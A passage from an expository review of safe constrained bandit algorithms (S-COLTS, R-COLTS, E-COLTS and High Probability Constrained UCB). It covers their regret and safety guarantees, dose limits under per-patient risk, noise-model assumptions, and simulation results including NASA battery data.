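A second version, R-COLTS, doesn't need a safe action. It draws several noise vectors, solves one linear program for each, and plays the solution that looks best. Its regret and total violation are both of order d^(3/2)√T, even if no action has any slack. With a risk setting of 0.05, it solves 87 linear programs in round 10,000, while the standard way to approximate DOSS would solve about 3.6 trillion for nine features and nine unknown limits.

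A third version, E-COLTS, draws only one noise vector per round but occasionally takes exploratory actions. Its proof assumes that some action has slack, but the learner doesn't need to know which one.

Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on one problem with nine features and nine unknown limits, using 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. Neither algorithm broke a limit. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and was 5.2 times as fast, taking roughly 0.2 milliseconds per round, compared with 1.2 for Safe-LTS. The extra speed could matter for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, but it would make no difference in a clinical trial.

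The test used noise about a tenth as large as the regret theorem requires. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the final check, not the noise. The zero action was also known to be safe from the start, so the test left out the phase in which S-COLTS estimates its slack.

That phase is a serious problem when patients differ. An action that is safe for one patient may have little or no slack for the next, and the learner may have no data on similar patients. Gangrade and Saligrama consider the usual assumption that one action is comfortably safe for everyone unrealistic, but they leave open how to avoid making it.

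### Limiting the realised cost

Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid that assumption with a model in which the safe action is obvious. The known effect g of a dose multiplies both the mean cost and the noise. At a dose of zero, g is 0, so the cost is exactly 0 for every patient. Any positive limit τ therefore leaves slack, and the user doesn't have to supply a safe action. Safe-LTS and ROFUL also rely on a zero action, but there it is safe only in expected cost.

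The largest safe dose depends on the patient's mean cost m at full dose, the noise scale κ and the permitted risk δ. In the first round, m is unknown, so the learner uses its upper bound on m. With τ = 0.5, κ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and an upper bound of 1, it can start with a dose of g = 0.34. If it later learns that m is 0.5 for such a patient, it can raise g to 0.51.

In later rounds, the algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, uses an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost. It takes the highest plausible m and computes the largest dose that would still be safe at that value. If the optimistic reward estimate is positive, it gives that dose; otherwise it gives none. Because it has only one dose to choose, it doesn't need the widened reward bounds of OPLB. Its regret is of order d√T, multiplied by a factor that grows with 1/τ.

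This bound doesn't contain δ, but greater safety (a smaller δ) still lowers the permitted dose. The regret doesn't measure that reduction because it compares the learner with an ideal doctor who knows m but has to keep the same margin for noise. The table shows how much the permitted dose falls for m = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, where a limit on expected cost would allow g = 1.

| Permitted risk per patient δ | g for κ = 0.2 | g if the noise is known to be Gaussian | g if the user assumes κ = 0.4 to be cautious |
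| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The expected reward is proportional to g, so limiting the risk to 5% already reduces the reward by about half. Because δ applies to each patient separately, a risk of 5% allows 50 bad outcomes on average among 1,000 patients. To keep the probability of even one bad outcome among them below 5%, the learner could set δ to 0.00005, which lowers g to 0.36.

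### What the noise model assumes

The learner needs a valid upper bound on κ. If the bound is too low, the limit no longer holds with the stated probability. Setting it too high gives every patient a smaller dose than necessary. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest estimating the bound from data when κ is unknown, but the learner still needs a cautious value for the first patients.

A stronger assumption is that the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. The learner divides each observed cost by g and gets

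C_t/g = ⟨X_t, μ⟩ + ξ_t,

where C_t is the observed cost, X_t lists the patient's features and ξ_t is noise. The noise in this adjusted measurement is the same for every positive dose, so a 1% dose reveals as much about a patient's response as a full dose. This removes the main statistical cost of cautious exploration, the weak signal from diluted actions.

Real measurements usually contain some noise that doesn't depend on the dose, such as errors in blood tests or day-to-day changes in symptoms that occur even without treatment. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by g = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 10. The learner's confidence intervals would then be much too narrow, and it might classify unsafe doses as safe. Even with a zero dose, the measured cost might not stay below τ in every round.

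The model also assumes that g is known, for instance from earlier studies, and has the same shape for everyone. Dragazis and Pacchiano say that separate known curves for benefit and toxicity would be easy to add. A curve that differs between patients in unknown ways would be harder to handle, because dividing by the wrong g distorts every estimate.

The simulations satisfy these assumptions. With limits from 0.1 to 1.0, the new algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limited only the expected cost. This confirms that the safety margin works, but a large difference was inevitable because the other algorithm was not designed to control individual outcomes. The violation rates also don't measure how much reward the new algorithm lost by choosing lower doses.

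A second test used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current in place of dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. A language model turned recent measurements into 2,048 features. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated its parameters as the true ones when evaluating the algorithm. The test shows that the method can handle many features, but not whether a real battery's temperature follows the assumed model. They leave a thorough study with clinical data to future work.
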